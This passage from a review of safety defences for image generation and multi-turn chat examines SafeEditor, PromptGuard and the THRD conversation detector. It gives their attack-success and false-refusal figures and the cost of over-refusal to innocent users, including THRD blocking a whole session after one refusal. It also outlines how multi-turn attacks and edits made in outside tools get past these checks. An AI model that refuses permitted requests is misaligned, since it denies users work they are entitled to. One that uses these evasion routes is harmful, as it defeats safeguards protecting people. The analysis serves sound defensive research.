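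SafeEditor's training used GPT-4o to judge pictures and rewrite the prompts of those it rejected. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then regenerated the pictures, for up to four rounds. In tests with the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeEditor reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 14.7% to 5.7%. PromptGuard, which acts on the prompt before the picture is generated, reduced it to 3.1%, but its pictures matched users' requests much less closely. SafeEditor's pictures matched almost as well as the originals.

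The results on false refusals look even better:

| Method | What it checks | Harmless pictures rejected, range over three prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| SafeEditor | Picture and prompt | 0–0.35% |
| GuardT2I | Prompt | 0.8–1.2% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 10.5–16.9% |
| LatentGuard | Prompt | 16.8–29.3% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 30.9–37.7% |

But the comparison favours SafeEditor. The researchers counted a picture as rejected only if SafeEditor still found it unacceptable after three rounds of editing. If it changed a harmless picture and then accepted its own version, that didn't count as an error, even though the user would have lost the picture they asked for and might not notice the change. GPT-4o labelled which test pictures were harmless, and it had also supplied the verdicts that SafeEditor learned from. The figures also don't show how many unsafe pictures each method missed, so a filter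 that never rejected anything would have had a perfect score.

LlavaGuard was the best image filter against Inception, but here it rejected between a tenth and a sixth of the harmless pictures. The rate for everyday pictures is probably lower, because these pictures came from prompts chosen to be harmful or to look harmful. Still, LlavaGuard may have done well against Inception partly because it rejects more pictures of every kind.

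Zhang and colleagues tested SafeEditor on single prompts, not on conversations. In its training examples, the prompt described the whole picture. After several edits in a conversation, the latest prompt might be only "make the balloon red", which gives SafeEditor less information about what the user wants to keep. Its changes would also carry over into the next turn, so a user who had spent ten turns on a picture would then be editing a version that the service had altered.

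### What detectors do in text conversations

None of the image defences above tracks how a conversation develops. Researchers have made more progress with text. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines a score for the latest message with a judgement of the conversation history, but all of its results are for text models.

At turn $t$, a language model gives the new message a risk score $R_t$ from 1 to 5. Another step judges whether the earlier conversation has been moving towards something harmful, and sometimes a further step judges whether the assistant's last reply could help an attacker. These two verdicts set an alarm level $A_{t-1}$, which is zero if neither found a problem. The total is

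$$F_t = R_t + \left(1 - \frac{R_t - 1}{4}\right) A_{t-1}.$$

The history counts most when the latest message looks innocent. For example, with a hypothetical alarm level of 3, a message that scores 1 on its own gets a total of 4, while a message that scores 5 stays at 5 because the history adds nothing to a score that high. The system adds a further penalty if the total hasn't fallen over the last three turns. It answers normally at low totals, cautiously at medium ones and refuses at high ones.

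Ma and colleagues compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, which they applied to each turn separately. They tested the defences against X-Teaming and Tempest, two automated methods for planning attacks over a conversation, using requests from HarmBench.

| Test | No defence | PROACT | SAGE | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming's ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 63.5% | 86.2% | 4.0% |
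| X-Teaming's ASR, Llama-3-8B | 86.7% | 47.4% | 17.5% | 1.6% |
| Tempest's ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Tempest's ASR, Llama-3-8B | 84.7% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| False refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 19.7% | 61.2% | 12.4% |
| False refusals, Llama-3-8B | 16.0% | 16.8% | 99.6% | 18.8% |

The per-turn defences stopped nearly all of Tempest's attacks, so not every multi-turn attack requires a conversation-level check. They mostly failed against X-Teaming, except for SAGE on Llama, which also refused almost every harmless prompt. THRD stopped both attacks with only a small rise in false refusals. In more than 70% of the attacks, THRD had no grounds to refuse until the second turn or later.

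The false refusal results come from tests on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Because these are single prompts, they don't show what happens to an innocent user in a long conversation, when the history can count against them. As Ma and colleagues write the rule, the penalty applies even when the total stays level for three turns, which would be normal during a series of harmless edits. The effect would depend on the size of the penalty and how close the user already was to a refusal.

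Once THRD refuses a request, it also refuses every later request in the conversation. Ma and colleagues chose this because reassessing the conversation would give attackers another chance, and they acknowledge that it suits services that put security first. The block that DeVilling observed in ChatGPT had a similar effect on later image requests.

Part of THRD's design would need to change for pictures. THRD checks the assistant's reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result at the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful text. In stepwise editing, however, the last reply contains the whole forbidden picture, so THRD would have to check it before the user receives it. The history judge would also need to understand pictures, because the words of an edit may show almost no sign of harm.

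### What the defences would cost innocent users

Someone who edits a holiday photograph over 20 turns gives a defence 20 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly refuses each edit with probability $p$, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With a false-refusal rate of 1% per turn, the chance that a harmless session is refused at least once is about 10% over ten turns and 18% over 20. If a service blocks only the refused edit, the user can reword it and carry on. In a service that works like THRD, the refusal ends the session, so nearly one in five users with harmless 20-turn sessions would have to start again. At the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, each percentage point of false refusals would affect about 40 million images a week.

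In practice, false refusals are probably not independent. A check that wrongly blocks one edit of a beach photograph is likely to wrongly block the next, because most of the picture stays the same. Fewer users would be affected than if the mistakes were independent, but those users would be refused repeatedly. Someone who works on medical illustrations or war photographs could find the service unusable, even if its average rate of false refusals was low.

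Nobody has measured how often these defences block harmless requests in multi-turn image editing with real users. The perplexity test came closest, but its conversations were simulated. The other measurements use single prompts or single edits, and the tests of Think-Twice, the Memory Scanner and the caption check included no harmless requests. Some defences that look strong may therefore be too strict to use, like the stricter check in *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, which blocked most harmless edits.

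Delay matters too, since people who edit step by step wait for every picture. The reasoning check in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* adds little because it reuses work the editor has already done. SafeEditor may have to draw the picture several more times. A detector that rereads the whole conversation does more work as the conversation grows. If each turn adds about the same amount of material, it processes

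$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

turns' worth over the whole conversation. That is 55 for a ten-turn session and 210 for a 20-turn one, while a per-turn check would process 10 and 20. A running summary would keep the cost down but could lose the detail that matters.

For stepwise editing, checking the current picture and the instruction together would avoid most of this problem. It would also be fairer to people with long sessions, because the number of edits would no longer count against them. Detecting attacks that assemble a request from words alone would still require checking the conversation history.

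### Edits made in another tool

These defences can work only if the service handles the step that makes the picture harmful. They would not have helped in Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's 2024 experiment, where an unguarded local model made the harmful edits. Wang and colleagues note that their own attack, unlike this one, needs no unguarded model, but an attacker can use whichever is easier.

The same method undoes SafeEditor's edits. If SafeEditor turns the clown's balloon yellow, the user can make it red again elsewhere. The service could prevent this only by refusing to draw clowns with balloons of any colour, which would block many harmless pictures to stop a few harmful ones.

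An attacker can also prepare a picture elsewhere and upload it for the final edit. The service then handles the harmful step but has no earlier turns to examine, so a detector that relies on the conversation history would have no data to use. A check of the picture together with the instruction would still have everything it needed.
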